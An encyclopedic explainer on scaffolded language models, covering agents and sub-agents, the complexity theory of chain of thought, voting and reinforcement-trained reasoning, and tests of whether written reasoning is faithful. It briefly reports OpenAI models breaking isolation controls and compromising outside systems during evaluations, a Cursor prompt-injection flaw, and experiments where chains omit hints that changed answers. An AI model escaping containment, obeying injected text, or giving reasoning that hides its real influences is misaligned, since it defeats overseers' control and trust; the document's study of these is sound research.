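# Scaffolded language models: chain of thought, personas, sub-agents and multi-step plans

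## What does a scaffold add to a generative model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. In chatbots, coding assistants and research agents, an ordinary program surrounds the model. This program writes the model's input, starts the computation, and then shows the output to a user, runs it as a command, or feeds it back into the model. Engineers call the program a *scaffold* or a *harness*. Some use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool definitions that exist before a run, and "harness" for the code that executes the run. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, drop the distinction because the code keeps rebuilding the instructions during the run.

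### Predicting the next token

Models work on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. ACM Queue's *Virtual Machinations* describes the core of a model as a single function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the token that follows. The probability of a whole text is then a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

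Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "room" 0.01 after "The", and "is" 0.3 after "The room". The text "The room is" has probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00015.

To produce text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it draws an end marker. Drawing tokens this way is called *sampling*, and it is why the same question can get different answers. A model used this way is a *generative model*.

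A user steers the process by supplying the start of the text, the *prompt*. If the prompt is c and the output is y, the formula becomes

$$P(y\mid c)=\prod_{t}P(y_t\mid c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The prompt changes what the model conditions on but leaves its *weights*, the numbers set by training, unchanged. After "The capital of France is", the model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris". If the prompt begins with a paragraph of alternative history in which the government moved permanently to Lyon, much of that probability shifts to "Lyon". A scaffold affects the model's output only by choosing the context c.

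### What one call lacks

A model retains nothing from one call to the next. Each call starts from the text the caller supplies, called the model's *context*, which has a maximum length. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because its scaffold pastes the earlier messages into each new input. A call also doesn't act on anything, so a model can output "I have booked the room" whether or not it is connected to a booking system. A call that goes straight to the answer leaves no room for intermediate work, because the model computes the first token of the answer in one pass through the network's layers, and the number of layers is the same however hard the question is.

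Gertler and colleagues say the minimum needed to turn a model into an agent is memory to carry state from call to call and tools to act on the environment, with a loop to connect them. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds feedback that the program can verify, such as the result of running a test.

There is a mathematical version of the point about memory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, starts from the fact that a deterministic model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Some computations are out of reach for such a machine however good its training. Schuurmans then attached an external memory, a plain dictionary of named entries, to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B and ran a short loop:

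1. Fetch the next prompt from a reserved slot in memory and fill in any stored values it refers to.
2. Call the model on that prompt.
3. Scan the output for assignments of the form name = "value" and write them to memory. An assignment to the reserved slot selects the next prompt.
4. Go back to the start, unless the slot now contains "halt".

With the right prompts in memory, the combination of model and memory exactly simulates a 15-state, two-symbol universal Turing machine, so in principle it can run any algorithm. Schuurmans changed none of the model's weights and restricted the code between model and memory to simple pattern matching, so that the code alone could not account for the result. To prove the result, he designed the prompts by hand and checked the model's output on every prompt that could arise. The proof shows what is possible with a loop and a memory, but it gives no reason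 to expect that a model in a loop will do any particular job well.

### Scaffolds, agents and personas

The introductory site AISafety.info calls "scaffolding" a fuzzy term and defines it as "code built up around an LLM in order to augment its capabilities". This definition excludes changes to the model itself, such as further training. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a fuller account, in which the scaffold determines what text the model receives, which tools are available, where state is stored, how results come back, when to check the work, how to recover from failures and when to stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites a familiar example from Anthropic's documentation, which describes the coding product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

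An *agent* is a model that a scaffold calls in a loop. Each output selects an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the next input. The loop runs until an output ends it or it reaches a limit. A single call is the simplest case, with one turn and no action.

A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so the model conditions its answer on it.

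A *persona* is a character, such as the polite assistant in a chatbot, whose manner, knowledge and aims the model's text expresses. People disagree about what a persona is beyond a pattern in text. A prompt can also call for several characters in one document, such as a planner and a critic who take turns, and these are called *sub-personas*. A *sub-agent* is a separate agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. The *orchestrator* is the agent that divides the task, starts the sub-agents and combines their results. It gives each sub-agent a text called a *brief*.

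Sub-personas share one context, while each sub-agent has its own. The two are easy to confuse because both may have names like "researcher" and "critic", and the same model may write the text for both. If the researcher and critic are sub-personas, everything the researcher wrote, including mistaken guesses and abandoned ideas, shapes the critic's lines. A sub-agent's context holds its brief, any general instructions from the scaffold, and the results of its own actions. It includes nothing else from other contexts unless the scaffold copies it in.

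### One task in four set-ups

An invented example of a task is to find a venue in Leeds for a one-day meeting of 40 people on 12 March, with lunch, for at most £2,000.

With **one call**, the model receives the request and returns a recommendation, such as "Canal Hall, which seats 60 and costs about £1,500". The name and price are a plausible continuation of the request, but nothing has checked the price, the date or the cost of lunch. A second sample might recommend a different hall.

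For a **chain of thought**, the input is the same request plus an instruction to work through the requirements first. The model now starts by calculating that lunch at £18 a head comes to £720, which leaves £1,280 for the room. Canal Hall is too expensive at £1,500, but the Mill Room at £1,100 brings the total to £1,820, so the model then gives the Mill Room as its answer. It ruled out Canal Hall because the £1,280 was already in its context when it compared the halls. The prices are still guesses from the training data. If the prompt had asked for a budget officer and an event planner to debate the choice, the set-up would be the same, with two sub-personas writing the working.

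An **agent with tools** can replace the guesses with real listings and quotes. The first call receives the request and a description of two tools, a venue search and a form for requesting quotes. It outputs a search query in a fixed format. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and appends three listings. The second call receives all of that and outputs a request for a quote from the Mill Room. The scaffold sends it and appends the reply, which says the room is taken on 12 March. The third call receives the whole record, including the refusal, and outputs a request to the Station Loft, which quotes £1,150 for the room and £19 a head for lunch from its own kitchen. The fourth call outputs the answer, which is the Station Loft at £1,910. The model only output text throughout, the scaffold ran the search and sent the requests, and the context grew with every call.

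In the last set-up an **orchestrator with two sub-agents** divides the job into room and lunch.

| Call | Text that enters | Text that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, first call | The request; instructions for starting sub-agents | Two briefs: a room for 40 on 12 March for up to £1,250; lunch for 40 for up to £750 |
| Room sub-agent, several calls | The room brief, then its own search results and quotes | Station Loft, free on 12 March, £1,150 |
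| Lunch sub-agent, several calls | The lunch brief, then its own search results and menus | Aire Catering, £17 a head, £680 in all |
| Orchestrator, last call | The request, both briefs, both reports | Station Loft with Aire Catering, £1,830 |

The orchestrator's context stays short because no listings or menus enter it, and the two sub-agents can work at the same time. But suppose the Station Loft's web page says it doesn't admit outside caterers. The room sub-agent would read this rule but not report it, because its brief covered only the room and its price. The £1,830 plan is £80 cheaper than the single agent's, but it could not go ahead. The single agent would have had the caterer rule and the lunch question in the same context, though that would not guarantee a correct answer.

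### The comparison with a computer

Millidge (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, compared a scaffolded model to a computer, and the comparison is still useful. The model is the processor, and the context is the working memory (RAM), which is small and directly available. A database of stored text is the disk, tools are the drivers that connect the machine to other equipment, and the scaffold is the program. Millidge also proposed a unit of work, the natural language operation, equal to roughly 100 tokens of output. GPT-4 performed about one per second, and Millidge estimated that its context of 8,000 tokens put it level with a Commodore 64.

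The comparison is apt in economic terms because a model, like a chip, is expensive to make and hard to take apart, while anyone can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon. Three years later, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports the same pattern in coding agents, whose scaffolds change much faster than companies retrain models. It also reports that a scaffold update can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

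Readers found the memory labels misleading. One argued that the context is less like RAM than like a processor's registers, the few slots wired directly to the computing unit, because a processor needs an instruction to load anything from RAM. On that view, a language model has far more register space than a modern processor, which has about 1,000 bits. An 8,000-token context has 80,000, at 10 bits a token. The reader thought this might explain why elaborate chains of calls came so long after GPT-3, because one call could already do a lot. Millidge agreed that the right label was unclear, but attributed the delay to GPT-3's unreliability and to how little time had passed. Schuurmans's machine, a few months older, had already used the external memory as RAM.

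Another objection was that Millidge counted one token as one bit. A token has tens of thousands of possible values, which makes it 13 to 17 bits. Another reader put the figure at about 2.5 bits because human text is so predictable. Millidge replied that the natural unit should be a unit of meaning, which nobody has yet defined.

Millidge himself raised a far more important difference, which is that models are less reliable than processors. A processor instruction has one correct result, and the chip produces it practically every time. "Summarise this document" has many acceptable results, and a model may return a poor summary, or a different one on each run. Programs can run billions of instructions because each one is reliable. If each call in a chain of 20 had an independent 95% chance of being right, and nothing caught the errors, the whole chain would come out right about 36% of the time.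 Much of a good scaffold, such as tests, retries and output checks, is there to deal with this unreliability.

One similarity between a scaffolded model and a digital computer creates a security risk. A computer stores both instructions and data as bits, and a model's context holds both as text, with little besides convention to distinguish them. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported vulnerability in the code editor Cursor, where text from outside users passed through the same channel as trusted commands, so the agent could act on it with its full authority over a database.

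### From hand-written wrappers to trained delegation

People were getting better results from models by arranging the text long before anyone spoke of agents. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists forum posts from 2020 in which users had GPT-3 write out an internal monologue before replying. According to AISafety.info, an early use of the scaffolding metaphor came in a paper on PromptChainer, a visual tool for linking prompts.

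Agents reached the wider public in spring 2023. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, put AutoGPT online on 30 March, and that Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, released BabyAGI at about the same time. According to its own description, AutoGPT "chains together LLM 'thoughts'" to pursue whatever goal the user sets. BabyAGI was simpler, with about a hundred lines of working code around an endless loop. The script took the first task from a list, had the model carry it out, and stored the result. It then called the model once to write new tasks based on that result and again to reorder the list. The model planned in text, and in Nakajima's first version it also carried out tasks only by writing text, which the script did not execute. Others soon added the means to act online.

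Kahn's article reported alarm about where this might lead. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought the most immediate danger was the cost, because the loops kept making paid calls to GPT-4. Some observers expected scaffolds to bring human-level AI quickly, but AISafety.info later noted that progress was much slower.

Developers have since moved much of the wrapper's work into training. *Reasoning models*, which arrived in 2024, write a long chain of thought without being told to, because reinforcement learning rewarded them for reaching correct answers that way. Coding agents came into wide use in early 2025 with Claude Code. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites figures that put spending on AI coding applications at an estimated $34 billion a year by September 2026. Training then extended to delegation. The Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement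 learning to train the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5, which could start a sub-agent as one of its actions, and reported runs with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such systems, found no other company in its sample that had openly disclosed this kind of training.

This kind of training makes the model and the scaffold harder to separate. A model that has learned when to delegate still needs a scaffold to start the sub-agents, but nobody has to plan by hand how to divide the work. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* adds that some models are reportedly trained for one particular scaffold, and may do worse in another for that reason alone.

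### How much difference the scaffold makes

Researchers can measure a scaffold's contribution by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold. Gertler and colleagues collect several such comparisons. On the hard tasks in CORE-Bench, which tests the ability to reproduce published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% with a purpose-built scaffold and 6.7% with AutoGPT. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, GPT-4 went from 2.7% to 28.3% when a later scaffold replaced an early one. The weakest evidence comes from a set of only 50 mobile programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) with one scaffold and six (12%) with another.

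Few of these comparisons equalise cost. In one, a single agent spent 20 minutes and $9 on a computer game that did not work, while a scaffold with several agents took 6 hours and $200 to produce a working one from the same prompt. Some of that gain may come from the extra spending. A test on 169 software tasks under tight context limits is better evidence. With the model and tasks held fixed, a package of scaffold changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

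A model's scaffold and prompt affect how it behaves as well as what it can do. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models broke through isolation controls and compromised outside systems. OpenAI later built a test for that tendency. In preliminary experiments, it found that its production scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions placed at the start of the context) could cut the measured rate more than a hundredfold compared with its research set-up. OpenAI reported this figure itself, and it applies only to that test.

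## How does writing out steps change what a model can do?

A model has the same number of layers for every question, which limits how many computations it can do in sequence in a single pass. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The seventh layer can use what the sixth computed for the current token and all earlier ones, but the sixth can't use anything the seventh computed. A longer input gives each layer more to compute in parallel but doesn't add layers, so a pass over ten thousand tokens has no more sequential steps than a pass over ten.

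Writing out steps gets round this limit because the model feeds each new token into its bottom layer on the next pass, so each pass can build on the result of the one before. With L layers and a chain of T tokens, the model can carry out up to about L × T steps in sequence. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this the model's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain. Only the written token returns to the bottom layer, so the bottom layers of the next pass can't use anything the top layers worked out but the model didn't write down.

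### A ball under five cups

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone then makes six swaps, each exchanging the cups in two positions. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces the right-hand column below.

| Swap | Ball is now at |
|---|---|
| (start) | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 |

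To write each line, the model needs only the previous position and the next swap, so the six-thousandth line is no harder than the sixth. The position works like a variable that a program keeps updating. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) makes this comparison for chains of thought in general.

A model that answers directly must produce "4" as its first token, but it can still succeed by combining swaps in parallel. With six swaps, one round of computation merges neighbouring pairs into three combined rearrangements, and two more rounds merge those into one. A list of 1,000 swaps takes only ten rounds, because each round roughly halves the list. A deep network can therefore answer directly for short lists, but a long enough list will need more rounds than the network has layers.

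For three or four cups, cleverer methods exist that need the same number of rounds however long the list is. Nobody has found one for five cups, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists. The puzzle becomes hard at five because, as David Barrington proved in the 1980s, any logical formula can be turned into a list of rearrangements of five objects whose final arrangement gives the formula's value. Anyone who could track five cups in a fixed number of rounds could therefore evaluate every formula in a fixed number of rounds.

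### Theorems about chains of different lengths

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits of logic gates, in which the *depth* is the longest path from input to output. Three classes of problem matter here, all with circuits whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n:

- **AC⁰** allows AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, at a depth that stays fixed as n grows.
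- **TC⁰** also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1.
- **NC¹** allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n. Five-cup tracking is among its hardest problems.

Each class contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰ but only conjecture that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰.

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, has a fixed number of layers, so without a chain it behaves like a fixed-depth circuit. Its class depends on how precisely it stores numbers. If the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, started from that limit and asked what t(n) written steps would add. Writing CoT(t(n)) for the problems that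 some transformer solves with that many steps, they proved

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine can solve within a given number of steps and a given amount of memory, respectively. There is also a second proven upper limit, of roughly t(n)² + n² steps of Turing machine time. The consequences depend on how the length of the chain grows with the length of the input.

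| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a Turing machine can do with about log n memory |
| About n | Anything a finite automaton can do, including cups with any number of swaps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Short chains are nearly useless in this theory. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where log n steps would help. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), gives the limit for such chains as TC⁰, the same as with no chain.

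In the proof that a long chain is enough, the model simulates a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that, to find the symbol under the machine's head, the model adds up all the head movements so far, finds the last step at which the head was in the same place, and reads what the machine wrote at that step. The chain serves as the memory, so the model never stores the machine's tape. Schuurmans, by contrast, needed an external dictionary to make a language model universal.

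The upper limits in the theorem hold for standard transformers, but the simulation needs three adjustments to them. Attention must spread evenly over the best-matching positions, no position may attend to itself, and each layer must be able to normalise a chosen part of its input instead of all of it. These adjustments are small, but because of them the theorem doesn't exactly describe the models people use.

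Feng and colleagues studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime so that each number is a single token. Assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, they showed that for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, there is an input length at which no log-precision transformer of that size gets every answer right when it answers directly. With a chain of thought, one network of constant size can write out a correct solution at every length. Five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, with five attention heads in each layer. A smaller network can write the whole solution even when a larger one can't give the answer directly, because each line of the solution takes very little computation.

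Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed that the number of bits of precision stays constant, as it does on real hardware. Without a chain, such a model can solve only problems in AC⁰. With T written steps, and internal vectors whose length grows with log n, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can. Mathematicians have proved that the five-cup puzzle lies outside AC⁰, so a constant-precision model can't solve it without a chain, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any conjecture. Many theorists still prefer to assume log precision, because a transformer with constant precision can't spread its attention evenly over an ever longer input.

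The log-precision results rely on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which was apparently still unproved in late November 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open whether TC⁰ equals P. Because P contains NC¹, a proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would have settled that question too. By 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) held 40 families of AI-produced results in theoretical computer science, including one on the Unique Games Conjecture, but none separates TC⁰ from NC¹. Anthropic then released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

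Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit on direct answers in 2024 that needs no conjecture, but it only applies to inputs of absurd length. As *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sets out, an L-layer model must fail at certain L-step tasks when

$$H\times d\times p\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where H is the number of attention heads, d the width and p the number of bits. For a toy model with two layers, 8 heads, width 64 and 16 bits, the left side is 8,192. The input would then need at least 8,192²⁵⁶ tokens, a number about a thousand digits long.

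These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, but training may never find that setting, so both groups also trained small transformers. Feng and colleagues tested theirs on the school tasks and two standard programming problems. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and handled inputs longer than any in training. Li and colleagues used four tasks, including combining rearrangements, as in the cup puzzle. On the three tasks that theorists believe are inherently serial, models without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while models with one succeeded even with few layers.

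Long chains have practical drawbacks that the theorems don't cover. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for deciding whether one point in a network leads to another takes a quadratic number of steps, so an input of 1,000 tokens could need a chain of around a million. Errors also build up along a chain, as they do across a scaffold's calls, so a model that gets 99.9% of cup positions right completes 1,000 swaps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

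### Many chains and one vote

Because a model samples its tokens, one question can produce many different chains. If x is the question, c a chain and y an answer, the probability of the answer is a sum over every chain the model might write:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

There are too many possible chains to compute this sum exactly, but sampling can estimate it. A program runs the model several times and counts the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. The share of runs ending in y approximates P(y | x). Taking the most common answer is *majority voting*, which Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced for chains of thought under the name "self-consistency". With Google's PaLM 540B, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting uses only finished chains, unlike tree search, which drops weak ones partway through.

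Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of five chains is right when three, four or five of them are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5\approx 0.683$$

Five chains therefore raise accuracy from 60% to 68%, and 25 would raise it to about 85%.

Real chains share errors because they come from the same weights and prompt. If the wording of a question misleads the model once, it will probably mislead it again. The 60% could be an average over two equal groups of questions, an easy group that the model gets right 90% of the time and a misleading group that it gets right only 30% of the time. Voting over five chains would raise accuracy to 99% on the easy group but lower it to 16% on the misleading one. Overall accuracy would be 58%, slightly worse than with a single chain.

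Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ. k correlated chains estimate average accuracy about as precisely as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example ρ is 0.375, so five chains are equivalent to two independent ones. However many chains a program samples, the vote can only converge on the model's most probable answer. Voting works better when a question has many possible answers, because mistakes then tend to be spread across different answers. A correct answer with 40% of the probability will win a large enough vote if no wrong answer has more than 15%.

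### Links that the training data leaves out

A model whose probabilities were perfectly consistent would give the same P(y | x) whether it answered directly or summed over chains of thought. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, asked why trained models don't. They suggested that this happens because training data is local. Texts usually discuss closely connected things, and two things with only an indirect connection may never appear in the same text.

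Suppose a model has read many reports that relate rain to the level of a river, and many others that relate the river to ferry cancellations, but none that mention both rain and ferries. Heavy rain makes the river high 80% of the time. The ferry company cancels 90% of sailings when the river is high and 10% when it is low. The chance of a cancellation after heavy rain is then

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$$

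Suppose 40% of all sailings are cancelled. A model that answers directly will give a figure of about 40%, because it has learned nothing that would shift its answer. If it first writes down the likely river level, it uses two relationships it has learned well, and its answers average 74% over many samples.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that this gap exists in the simple case where the variables form a single chain of causes and effects. They then trained transformers from scratch on artificial data with more complicated relations, showing each model only a few variables at a time. Writing out intermediate variables made the estimates more accurate only when the training samples grouped variables that directly influenced one another. Models that trained on these local samples and reasoned in steps also needed much less data than models trained on all the variables together. This explanation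 is separate from the argument about depth, because a network with enough layers for the ferry calculation could still get it wrong if it hadn't learned in training to combine the two relations in one pass.

### From prompts to a trained habit

A prompt can make useful chains of reasoning more probable without changing the model. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had models write their working in a "scratchpad". In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before the question, which raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. Kojima and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that examples weren't necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simple word problems.

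In later experiments, examples helped even when their reasoning was wrong. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the form of a chain matters at least as much as its content, which would fit the argument about depth. Alternatively, the examples may only prompt the model to use a format from its training data, while the model supplies the correct reasoning itself.

Reinforcement learning removes the need for a reminder. In its simplest form, the training works like this:

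1. The model writes several chains and answers for a problem whose correct answer, y*, is known.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own. If three attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.375, so correct attempts score +0.625 and wrong ones −0.375.
4. An update to the weights makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more probable and those in the others less probable.

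Over many problems, this raises the expected reward, which is the earlier sum over chains with the correct answer filled in:

$$\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,P(y^{*}\mid x,c)$$

When training rewards only the final answer, a model can learn to check its work without being told to. If chains that include a check end in correct answers more often, checking becomes more common. But this reward does not directly encourage the model to write an honest account of how it reached its answer.

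*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from a base model without first showing it any human-written chains. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers in the required format. During training, the chains grew much longer, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A majority vote over 64 samples reached 86.7%, so the model's errors still varied enough between samples for voting to help.

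Researchers dispute how much of this was new ability. Yue and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. Training seems mostly to have made successful chains more frequent in those models. This was still a large practical gain, since users usually want the first answer to be right.

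Models that aren't sold for reasoning have since started writing out steps too. An analysis by Maini (2025), listed in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, links this "thinking out loud" by "non-thinking" models to reasoning text in OpenAI's training data. Maini's test case was the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. A chatbot asked to produce one may print a fish, correct itself and try again, all in its visible answer.

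### Fixing the order of a chain

A prompt can shape a model's written reasoning even when the model reasons step by step without being asked. The prompt can also set the order of the parts, which matters because each token depends only on the text before it. If a model states a decision and then lists its doubts, the listed doubts can't have affected the decision.

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) prompt a model to work through moral dilemmas by writing five sections in the first person. The model describes a protagonist, lists everyone with a stake in the decision, follows the consequences of each option at least two steps ahead, states what remains uncertain, and only then commits to a choice. They tested the prompt on 100 everyday dilemmas with four models. Two of the four, Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5 and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, also served as judges and counted the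 stakeholders and uncertainties in the answers.

When the four models were given the ordinary instruction to think step by step, 15–31% of their answers named at most one affected party, and 50–72% expressed no doubt. Under the five-section prompt, these rates fell to 0–1% and 1–24%. One of the four, xAI's grok-4-1-fast-reasoning, was a current reasoning model, and its share of answers expressing no doubt fell by 44 percentage points. Its training to reason had evidently not made it routinely state doubts about moral questions.

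The five-section answers were also five to seven times as long, which gave them more room for names and doubts. After a statistical adjustment for length, the advantage remained for the OpenAI and xAI models but disappeared for the two from Anthropic. Cooper and Velásquez then tried a "verbose" prompt that asked for detailed reasoning from every relevant perspective, with uncertainty stated before the decision. They capped the length of each model's verbose answers based on the length of its five-section answers. The table compares the two prompts using Cliff's δ, which is how often a five-section answer scored higher than a verbose one minus how often it scored lower.

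| Model | δ, parties named | δ, doubts stated | Verbose answers with at most one party | Verbose answers with no doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | +0.90 | +0.93 | 3% | 14% |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | +0.79 | +0.13 | 1% | 0% |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | +0.88 | +0.65 | 1% | 4% |
| grok-4-1-fast-reasoning | +0.14 | −0.44 | 0% | 0% |

The five sections clearly led three models to name more parties. Cooper and Velásquez report the same for doubts, but their figures show a large advantage in only two models and a disadvantage in Grok, whose verbose answers were longer than its five-section ones. The verbose prompt also removed most of the original failures. It did better than the five sections for the two Anthropic models, where the five sections still left 20–25% of answers with no stated doubt. A single sentence asking for perspectives and uncertainty therefore accounts for much of the improvement.

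Tests on claude-sonnet-4-6 removed one section of the five-section prompt at a time. Answers mentioned fewer parties without the stakeholder section and far fewer doubts without the uncertainty section. Removing the protagonist or the final commitment changed neither count. The model mostly wrote what each section requested, and the counts don't measure whether its decisions were any better. In one dilemma about a team member who falls ill, the answer to the ordinary prompt mentioned only "the team member", while the answer to the five-section prompt called the sick colleague Maya and named six parties.

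Some evidence suggests that the prompt affected behaviour as well as wording, at least in the smallest OpenAI model. On separate safety tests, gpt-5.4-nano refused 68% of dangerous requests with the five-section prompt, up from 51%. It also refused 23.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 13.6%.

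## Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but this order doesn't prove that the chain led to the answer. The model may have been able to answer without the chain, or something in the prompt that the chain never mentions may have determined the answer. Researchers call a chain *faithful* if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for faithfulness: each step must affect the outcome, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the steps must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound.

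Most experiments test only part of this question. Some test whether the model needs the chain of thought, some whether changing the chain changes the answer, and some whether the model mentions what influenced its answer. Many disputes about faithfulness come from treating a result on one of these questions as an answer to another.

### Three tests on one problem

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem about an imaginary population in which 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The question is what percentage of the whole population has at least four, and the options are 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and chose 7.2%.

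To test whether the model needed these steps, a researcher can cut the chain after its first sentence, or delete it, and ask for the answer immediately. If the model still chooses 7.2%, it didn't need the missing steps.

A researcher can test whether the answer depends on the chain's contents by removing a step or inserting an error. Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in a chain and let the model continue. It calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly nearer. A model that noticed the error or went back to the question would have chosen 7.2%.

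To test whether the model mentions its influences, a researcher can add a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 24%". Suppose the model switches from 7.2% to 24% and explains only that the question is about people who own TVs. The hint changed the answer, but a reader couldn't tell that from the chain of thought. If the model stays with 7.2%, the run doesn't count, because the hint had no visible effect.

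A model can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, it might multiply 0.24 by 0.3 correctly without writing out its reasoning, but still follow an error once it is in the text and mention the professor every time.

### The experiments of 2023

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the hint test. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains contained arguments for the wrong option and no mention of the pattern. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* notes that this experiment varied the prompt and didn't intervene on the chain. The result is evidence that the question can affect the answer in ways that don't appear in the chain,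 but it doesn't measure how much the chain contributes.

Lanham and colleagues did intervene on the chain. They sampled 100 chains per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. It sometimes influenced answers without improving accuracy much. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet truncating it affected answers more than on any other set except algebra.

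The chain might also help the model in ways other than through its stated reasoning, and two further tests checked for this. Replacing the chain with dots, which gave the model extra tokens but no content, didn't raise accuracy. Paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals, which suggests that the model wasn't storing information in its choice of words.

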